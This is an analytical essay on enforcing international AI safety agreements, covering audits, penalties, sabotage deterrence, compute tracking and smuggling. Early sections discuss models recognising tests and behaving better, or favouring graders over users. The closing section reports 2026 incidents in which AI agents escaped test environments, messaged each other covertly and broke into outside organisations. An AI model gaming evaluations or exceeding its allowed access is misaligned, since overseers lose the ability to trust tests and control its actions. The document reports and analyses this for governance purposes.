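Auditors cannot test every use of a model. If customers can connect it to any of 20 tools, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. Auditors who tried a thousand would cover about 0.1% of them. They can choose the most dangerous ones, but they may not think of the combination that a criminal discovers.

Auditors also miss models they aren't shown. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers only the largest reinforcement learning run, so a smaller run could go wrong unnoticed. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but the public will not learn the results. Tests of a finished model also come too late to catch problems during development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues in its discussion of the Hugging Face incident.

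The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which Apollo Research lists among the reasons for wider access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. The same research programme found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they expect a grader to want over what the user asked for.

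Suppose Corvane's model gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests in ordinary use. If it recognises nine tests in ten and gives no harmful answers in those, auditors will measure a rate of 0.2%, below the 0.5% limit. More tests of the same kind will not help, because two million would give the same 0.2% as two thousand. Auditors need different evidence, such as records of real use, test conditions that closely resemble it, or signs inside the model that it is processing a request as a test. This is one practical reason for auditors to work inside a company, where such evidence is kept.

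Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science of auditing is less developed than discussion of it suggests. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can debate what it means and develop standards. Her argument applies much more to any certificate that a model is "aligned" than to checks on who can copy the weights, where auditors have decades of experience.

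### What a clean audit is worth

A clean audit shows that particular auditors, with particular access, found no violation in the versions and records they examined. How much confidence this should add depends on how often the audit would have caught a real problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit catches 7 of those 10 and never raises a false alarm. Of the 93 models that pass, 3 are still flawed, so a pass reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 3%. If the flawed models usually recognise the tests and the audit catches only 2, then 8 of the 98 that pass are flawed, and a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%.

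Nobody yet knows the real detection rate for loss-of-control risks. Researchers can estimate it by training models with deliberate flaws and counting how many the auditors find, although natural flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones. If a second audit also catches 70% of flaws, and its misses are independent of the first audit's, the chance that a model that passes both is flawed falls to about 1%. But two auditors who run the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws, so the second audit will add very little.

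## What could be done to a state or company that breaks the rules?

The options for responding to a violation found by an audit or inspection range from asking a developer to fix a fault to bombing its data centre. Brundage, who favours an inspection agency for AI, concedes that creating one would not settle how governments should deal with a country that refuses to follow the rules.

| Response | Who could order it | Legal basis | How quickly it would work |
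|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and publicity | Auditor, national regulator or international agency | Audit contract, licence terms or treaty | Hours to weeks |
| Suspended licence | National regulator | Licensing law | The same day, if the law allows emergency orders |
| Fines and liability | Regulators and courts | National or EU law | Months to years |
| Loss of market access | Importing governments | Trade-law exceptions for safety and security | Weeks to impose, often years to change a government's conduct |
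| Denial of chips and cloud services | Exporting governments, acting through their companies | Export-control law | Minutes for cloud services, months or more for chips |
| Sanctions | Governments, the EU or the UN Security Council | National or EU law, or Article 41 of the UN Charter | Days to impose, months or years to hurt |
| Remote or physical shutdown | National regulator, or the states that control a built-in switch | National law, or consent given in a treaty | Seconds to days |
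| Sabotage | A government, usually in secret | Disputed; the attacker might claim self-defence | Months to prepare, with uncertain results |
| Military force | The Security Council, or a state that claims self-defence | Articles 42 and 51 of the UN Charter | Hours, once forces are in place |

These times are rough, and they assume that the necessary law or treaty already exists.

The mildest response to a violation is to fix the problem, which may leave no record. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it, and nobody recorded the incident because no rule required them to. August wants developers to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, with independent audits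 that also cover testing. Regulators need records of earlier offences to treat repeat offences more severely.

Suspending a licence is the fastest serious penalty for a company. The regulator of Corvane, the imaginary developer, could order it to stop training the same day, although Corvane might persuade a court to delay the order. Fines take longer, and a rich company may treat them as a business expense. If Corvane had $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3%, the EU's usual ceiling for general-purpose models, would be $600 million. That is a poor deterrent if Corvane could earn $2 billion by releasing a forbidden model before its competitors. Victims could also sue, but a catastrophe might cost more than the company is worth, and its owners would not have to pay the rest.

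The threat of prison may deter managers and researchers more than a fine would deter their company. An anonymous contributor to the Millennium Project, from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, wanted international criminal law and Interpol to enforce a UN convention on AGI. But Interpol mostly passes requests between national police forces and cannot arrest anyone itself. Scher and colleagues suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. The obvious court for such a case is the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

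A cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends that these companies check who their customers are and report how much compute each one uses. But Corvane owns its data centres, so losing cloud services would hardly affect it. An export ban would stop its next delivery of chips but leave the 8,000 chips in its hidden data centre running.

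A remote shutdown could reach those chips. Scher and colleagues describe several options that go beyond their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters. Governments could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. If each approval lasted 30 days, a violator's chips would stop within a month without an attack. But older chips would not have this lock, and every government would have to trust the others not to withhold approval over an unrelated quarrel.

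### What the proposals provide

Suppose satellite pictures lead the United States to suspect that Corvane's third data centre is breaking the rules. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would notify Corvane's government, the Director-General and the US–China Executive Council. Corvane's government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, the council could agree to an inspection, and the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

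Even this timetable could be too slow. Corvane's 8,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, in about 3.6 days, before its government had to explain itself. The draft's rules on disputes and inspections also set no deadline for the council's decisions.

If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on the offending AI project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its data centres. Except in an emergency, states must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A state that attacks must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

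Under the voting rules, the United States and China must both agree before inspectors can enter a suspected site, but any party with "credible evidence" can bomb the site without a vote. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but either country could block a finding against itself. A government that could not get an inspection approved might conclude that force was easier.

The legal basis for force is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and argue that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but it is much harder to justify attacking a training run that might later lead to a dangerous system. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for its preventive bombing of an Iraqi reactor. The promise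 not to retaliate would not bind a country that had not signed the agreement, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms, and that explicit rules make the threat clearer and help to prevent its misuse. Their argument is a good reason to limit an attacker's targets and aims, but it does not justify letting the attacker judge its own evidence.

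The conditional AI safety treaty stops well short of this. Scholefield and colleagues rely on member states to make a developer pause when the AI safety institutes call for it. This could work if Corvane had deceived its government, because the government could suspend the company's licence. But the proposal contains no specific penalty for a government that had helped to hide the data centre.

The Millennium Project's other contributors on enforcement made very different proposals. Yudong Yang of the Alibaba Research Institute proposed inspections, fines and sanctions. Juan Del Ser, of the Spanish research centre Tecnalia, wanted owners to be accountable in every country where people use their systems. Irakli Beridze put trust and verification first. Karl Schroeder, a science fiction writer, thought legislators could control only hardware. He suggested building unalterable goals into every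 AI chip, but nobody yet knows how to write goals that would reliably keep an advanced system safe.

An anonymous contributor, retired from the OECD, made the most drastic proposal, a right to invade a country and replace its leaders to stop it from producing a "doomsday device". At the other extreme, Ben Goertzel thought global control of AGI would require "1984-style fascist enforcement", partly because a given level of intelligence would need fewer and fewer computers. If he is right about the computers, sanctions and air strikes would become less useful, because violators would increasingly be small groups rather than governments.

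### When does a penalty deter?

The prisoner's dilemma example assumed that punishment always follows detection, but often it does not. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect a violation, *s* the chance that punishment follows detection, *L* the violator's loss and *G* its gain. A penalty then deters if

*d* × *s* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a violator gains 10 from breaking the rules and loses 30 if punished, and inspectors detect 80% of violations. If 30% of detected violations are punished, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × 30 = 7.2, which is less than the gain. If 50% are punished, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the gain. The two are equal when about 42% are punished. At the 30% rate, better inspections alone would not remove the incentive to break the rules, because even perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 9.

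The formula assumes that the violator knows these chances, cares only about the average outcome, and keeps its gain after punishment. If the punishment also takes away the gain, for example by destroying the forbidden model and every copy, the condition becomes *d* × *s* × (*L* + *G*) > *G*, and the break-even point falls to about 31%. The formula also leaves out the harm to the punishers. A country that stops selling chips loses revenue, and one that bombs a data centre risks war, so potential violators may doubt the harshest threats most.

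A coalition can make punishment more likely by changing how it votes. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a general model of a coalition facing an attacker, says the voting rule is the only part of the attacker's calculation that the coalition fully controls. One option is a penalty that starts automatically unless members vote to stop it. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. They came back this way in September 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. But an automatic penalty makes it easier to punish a country over a false alarm.

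Another penalty requires no vote, because the other side can abandon the agreement too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the defector's better chance of winning the race with the safety that both sides lose. Suppose a country values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −200. If defecting first raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, its expected gain is 5. If the renewed race also raises the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, its expected loss is 20. The agreement therefore holds, provided that the government believes the risk of catastrophe is real.

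### Actors that expect a decisive advantage

Penalties are much less effective against a state or company that expects a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes as the ability to get its way across all forms of power indefinitely. If the gain in the first example were 1,000 instead of 10, the loss would have to exceed 2,500 even if half of all detections led to punishment. The winner might also become too powerful for anyone to punish, and then no threatened loss would deter it.

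*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. In its model, a nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from nuclear war and *I* is a fixed cost. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 5, the prize must exceed 950 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, but only about 17 if it has a 90% chance. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines to keep that chance low. The model assumes that the loser of an AGI race would have no equivalent way to hit back.

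Punishment has to arrive before the violator succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the chance that inspectors catch a secret project in time as 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *m* is their average number of findings per month and *w* is the number of months the project needs. In its example, a 32% chance is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. With that chance, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a violation, which implies that the project needs about a year.

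But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would have to find violations in about five months on average. Such intensive inspection might burden countries more than the agreement benefits them, in which case they would not join.

Penalties may not deter some actors. A leader who expects to lose power might ignore a penalty that would fall on the country years later, and a group that wants a catastrophe would consider one a success. An agreement can only make a violation by such actors physically difficult or interrupt it.

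### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might sabotage each other's AI projects without any treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and hope the threat deters anyone from trying. Sabotage would start covertly and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres.

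The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states would threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like MAIM may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see and damage the other's projects.

Detecting violations may be harder than responding to them. Hendrycks proposes acting against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, objects that developers would approach full automation gradually, so rivals could not easily tell when they had reached it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also warns that rivals' progress is hard to see. Recent experience supports these concerns. Even METR's evaluators, working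 inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make that judgement from outside.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that deterrence does not require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that cut off the country's electricity, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders noticing. Abecassis also thinks a recursion might happen too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections leave months to years to respond.

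Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last good one. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace.

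Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a country has little reason to give up its project if the alternative is losing it to sabotage. For example, if success is worth 1,000 and a failed attempt loses 100, a country can expect to gain by trying unless sabotage works more than about 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still make a determined rival spend money on protection, push it towards less risky methods and reveal its intentions. MAIM might therefore slow a rival down, but it can't be relied on to stop one.

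Other critics fear that MAIM would start wars. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and worry that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway, but a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may also feel obliged to act on weak evidence to protect its credibility.

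In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn even a small lead into dominance. Wildeford and Delaney also argue that a state may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it, but elsewhere they describe early attacks as warnings. An untraced attack may fail as a warning, because engineers who find a ruined training run and no culprit may assume it was a bug and start again.

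Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to a treaty, because states under threat would have a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis calls a version of this argument circular, since states would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would instead tie the threat to chip factories and large data centres, which outsiders can monitor. He later co-wrote the MIRI draft, which takes this approach.

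Stronger cyber defences could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is better than a race because it would slow both sides, but warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose discouraging conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If a country could survive its rival's lead, the rival would gain less from cheating, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter cheating.

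### Rewards for compliance

Benefits can also deter cheating if a country loses them when inspectors catch it. In the example where punishment followed only 30% of detections, the expected loss was 2.8 less than the gain. Suppose the country also receives computing time worth 3.5 and loses it automatically on detection. That adds 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 to the expected loss, making it equal to the gain. To get the same result through harsher punishment alone, the coalition would have to raise the loss it imposes from 30 to about 42, because it punishes so few of the violations it detects.

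Under the MIRI draft, only members could run large AI clusters, and only under supervision. Scholefield and colleagues consider joint research, shared AI resources and trade as possible rewards, and find shared resources and trade the most promising. They also cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That suggests combining rewards with penalties.

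Rewards can be expensive because every compliant country collects them every year. Giving 100 countries computing time worth $500 million each would cost $50 billion annually. Some governments might also threaten to start dangerous projects so that they are paid to stop, a danger familiar from the 1994 deal that gave North Korea fuel oil for freezing its reactors. Offering the same benefits to every compliant member would reduce the incentive to make such threats.

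The reward could also help a country cheat. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplying chips as a reward would carry a similar risk. A safer reward is access to models and computing time in supervised data centres abroad, which the host could cut off within minutes. Recipients would need protection, such as a rule that the host could cut them off only after the international agency had found a violation.

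Such access would be of little value to the United States and China, which have their own models and data centres. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that leading countries might welcome sharing because it could give them more of the world market. But the main benefit the United States and China could offer each other is restraint, and neither is likely to give up much in return unless inspectors can confirm the other's restraint.

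## What could disrupt enforcement?

An agreement with skilled inspectors and credible penalties could still break down for reasons largely unrelated to either. When The Millennium Project asked about such disruptions in 2023, the longest answer came from the retired OECD contributor who had also proposed a right to invade. It listed a war over Taiwan, extreme climate change, authoritarian governments strengthened by AI surveillance, disinformation that weakens democracies, mass job losses, frequent attacks with AI-enabled weapons, and a chain of collisions in orbit that knocks out telecommunications. The contributor wanted designers to test any regime against such events in advance and to build in spare capacity for events nobody foresees.

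Ben Goertzel expected job losses to cause the most trouble. He thought rich countries would need to pay their citizens a basic income but would be too greedy to help poor countries, where hunger would then lead to war and terrorism. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science pointed to open-source models, open data and many small participants who share computing power. Juan Del Ser named governments whose national rules conflict with global ones, secret research by large companies, and the lack of a strong global institution.

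None of the papers estimates how likely these disruptions are. Climate change and poverty would strain any treaty, and an AI agency could do little about either. The table covers narrower causes that negotiators could plan for.

| Kind | Cause | Possible remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Refusal to join | Benefits for members, sanctions on others | The United States and China are hard to sanction |
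| Political | Withdrawal | Long notice, and surrender of large chip clusters | A departing government may ignore both |
| Political | Security Council veto | Penalties that start unless members vote to stop them | A false alarm starts them too |
| Political | War | Neutral inspectors, and equipment that keeps recording | The host can withhold the recordings |
| Political | Change of government | Laws that require the legislature's consent to leave | A government can stay in and stop cooperating |
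| Technical | Hidden or smuggled chips | Tracking from the factory onward | It starts too late for chips already sold |
| Technical | Better training methods | Lower compute limits, or limits on research | Many more people and places to inspect |
| Institutional | Capture by a state or industry | Staff on the agency's own payroll, with limits on moving to and from industry | Fewer experts qualify |
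| Institutional | Lack of money or expertise | A fee on AI chips | Governments have to collect it and pass it on |
| Institutional | Slow decisions | Fixed deadlines | Less time to weigh doubtful evidence |
| Institutional | Cyberattack on the inspectorate | Separate copies of its records | More places to attack |

### Governments that refuse, leave or go to war

The effect of a country refusing to join depends on which country it is. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country, using economic sanctions where benefits were not enough. This is plausible for countries that make no advanced chips, because the coalition could stop selling them new ones. But that coalition could not form if the United States or China refused.

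Keeping both countries in the agreement would be harder than getting them to join. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that both would still be members after ten years would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After 20 years it would be about 13%. The agreement in the MIRI draft might have to last for decades, so even a small yearly risk of departure would matter a great deal.

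Elections could disrupt enforcement. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice and rejoined once, as the presidency changed parties. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. It could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, but courts might not uphold it, and a president who opposed the agreement could remain in it while refusing to admit inspectors.

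A war over Taiwan could halt production of most advanced chips, which would slow AI development everywhere. But it could also end the factory records that inspectors use to account for chips, and the governments at war would have a strong military reason to train AI in secret. If inspectors had to leave, they might keep cameras and meters running so that they could later reconstruct what happened in their absence. The IAEA tried this in Iran, where some cameras kept recording after February 2021, but Iran withheld the recordings and then removed 27 cameras in June 2022.

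The Security Council's veto is easier to work around, because members could agree in advance to restrict chip sales to a violator under their own laws. A violator with its own chip factories and a large home market could still withstand such restrictions for years.

### Finding hidden computing power

Even if every government stayed in, inspectors might not know where all the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

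- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared
- preventing escape from the control regime, which means making sure that chips in monitored facilities do only permitted work

They then ask how small a violation can get before each kind of policy stops working. They call that point the "enforcement breaking point" and express it as a compute threshold or an equivalent measure, such as the size of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus mostly on monitoring declared facilities.

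Control of new chips does not depend much on the threshold, because so few companies are involved in making them. Advanced AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and on high-bandwidth memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Secret chip factories might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

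Inspectors can also manage chips inside a monitored facility at any threshold, because they know where each chip is and can have the power cut if they can't confirm what the chips are doing. A lower threshold makes this more expensive because there are more facilities to monitor.

Inspectors have to search for hidden capacity without knowing where it is. Smaller sites are harder to find because they employ fewer people, use less electricity and look more like other commercial buildings. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI has located facilities that house only 15% of them, or about 3 million. The low share partly reflects Epoch AI's method, since it searched only for large facilities and relied on public information. It could still trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other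 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (a unit that counts chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100). Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment that is visible in the images. The figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,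 although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Whether that gap is tolerable depends on the limit inspectors must enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that would ban training above a stated amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but they would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ in under ten months.

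A high limit on computing power is much easier to enforce, but it permits more capable models. The MIRI draft sets a low limit, which is harder to enforce. It allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find. Corvane's hidden hall, with 8,000 chips, is close to the minimum size a satellite search would catch.

Detection is easier if governments control all new chips, because inspectors then have to find existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. No new chips would reach the secret sites, and the old ones would gradually fail or become outdated. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave out commercial and legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home.

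### Smuggled chips

Control of new chips also depends on stopping smugglers, who have already moved large numbers of them past American export controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which would be roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each.

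The estimated 140,000 smuggled chips are less than 1% of the world's AI chips, but enough for 14 sites with 10,000 chips each. If officials can't tell whether smugglers moved 10,000 chips or 300,000, they also can't say how much computing capacity is hidden.

These cases are an imperfect guide to an international agreement. The export controls were American, and China's government had little reason to help enforce them. Under a joint agreement, the buyer's government would also have promised to stop the trade, so smugglers would face police in both countries. But a government that secretly wanted the chips could protect the smugglers, and its promise would make the trade look safer than it was.

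The main remedy is to track each chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten would also have governments refuse by default any transfer to anyone outside the regime. They find no cluster size at which tracking suddenly fails, but they note that stealing chips in transit becomes more useful to a violator as a violation requires fewer chips.

### Better methods and fixed limits

That number falls whenever developers find more efficient training methods. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would then take

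*C*(*t*) = 10²⁴ / 6^*t*

after *t* years. The requirement reaches 10²² when 6^*t* = 100, which gives *t* = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.57 years. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could finish the run in 30 days at 40% of their top speed.

| Years from now | Compute for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 965 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 161 |
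| 2 | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 27 |
| 2.57 | 10²² FLOP | 10 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 |

If the MIRI draft's limits of 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP stayed fixed, a developer who needed two inspectors' signatures to train a model could train an equally capable one with no signatures about two years and seven months later. The ban would weaken at the same rate, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 10²⁶ today.

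The sixfold rate is an assumption. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate for their own limit that works out at about threefold a year, which would stretch the 2.57 years to 4.2. An agreement might also slow progress by ending the large experiments that produce many of the efficiency improvements, and a method that helps a huge training run may do less for a small one. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better chips also fit the same computing power into smaller facilities, and that new methods let developers train a model over slower connections between sites.

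One response is to keep lowering the limits, in this example by a factor of six every year, and to inspect ever smaller sites. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. If one team can inspect 50 sites a year, 1,000 sites need 20 teams and 20,000 sites need 400. Not all of these buildings contain AI chips, but someone would have to find out which ones do. More and more of the owners would be universities, hospitals and small companies with little connection to the race for superintelligence.

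Governments could instead try to slow the improvements. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If such rules cut the rate of improvement from sixfold to twofold a year, the requirement would take about 6.6 years to fall to 10²², about four years longer than at the sixfold rate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would achieve.

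Its drawbacks could be considerable. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may fit on a few pages, so they would have to examine what researchers write and discuss. This would seriously intrude on universities. Work on more efficient AI also has harmless uses, such as running a medical program on a cheap computer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement as a whole would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

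Chip limits alone could provide a few years of delay, which might be very valuable, but they can't provide the decades that Scher and colleagues may want. Even if research progress only halved the computing power needed each year, the requirement would fall by a factor of about a million over 20 years. A ban that long would depend almost entirely on the research limits, which nobody knows how to verify well.

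### A weak or captured inspectorate

Governments could also use the inspections for their own purposes, as they have before. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The reports badly damaged the inspectorate's reputation, and that December the Security Council replaced it with one whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. An AI agency could employ its own inspectors from the start, but it would then have to match the salaries that employers pay the specialists they lend.

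Industry can also gain influence by writing the rules itself. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to plan their own standards body, which might define how companies report incidents. He also objects that the White House accord of September sends audit reports to each company's own board and not to any public authority. Görgen writes as a critic, but this objection is sound. The companies have expertise that governments lack, so they should help write the technical standards, but a public authority should also be told when a company breaks them.

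A single state can also gain similar influence through funding. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so an agency funded the same way would run short of money if Washington paid late or not at all. A fee on chips would spread the funding among their owners. At $10 a year for each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, it would raise about $200 million, enough to pay 400 specialists $500,000 each. The fee would be trivial for the owner of a $31,000 chip, and collecting it would give the agency another record of who owns which chips.

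An agency that held details of every large data centre would also attract hackers. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car park beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Besides stealing secrets, an attacker could alter the chip register, and inspectors might then accuse an innocent country or overlook a guilty one. Several countries could hold copies of the register so that a change in one would stand out, but each copy would be another target for thieves. The most sensitive material, such as model weights and training code, would be safer if it never left the inspected site.

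### When AI agents left their test environments

An understaffed inspectorate would depend heavily on companies to notice and report their own violations. Several incidents in 2026 tested how well they do this, the best known being the attack on Hugging Face in July. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that agents in an internal OpenAI test had found a way to communicate and reach the internet as early as May. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, but its response team didn't know that the agents were exchanging messages. The agents resumed within days. METR later counted more than 700 agents that took part in the attack.

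OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations, none of which had noticed. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, the models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) dates the incidents back to April.

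In September Anthropic announced a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained control of an outside system and read one person's personal information. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases.

Other incidents came to light in different ways. The table lists who found them and when other people learned of them.

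| Developer | What its agents did | Who found it | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entered one outside system in January | Anthropic, on a second search | September |
| Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian health statistics portal in June | OpenAI, in a later review | 10 September |
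| OpenAI | Used US government websites in unintended ways | OpenAI's review, with some activity found by Transluce | 25 September |
| OpenAI | Left about 18,000 messages on a German wiki | Nightingale Collective, an outside group | 4 September |
| Meta and Google | Entered outside systems during tests by Irregular | Irregular says it told both in late July | Meta in August, Google in September |

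The activity varied in severity. Much of what OpenAI had reviewed was ordinary research on public pages. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no access to private data at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved. Transluce separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website.

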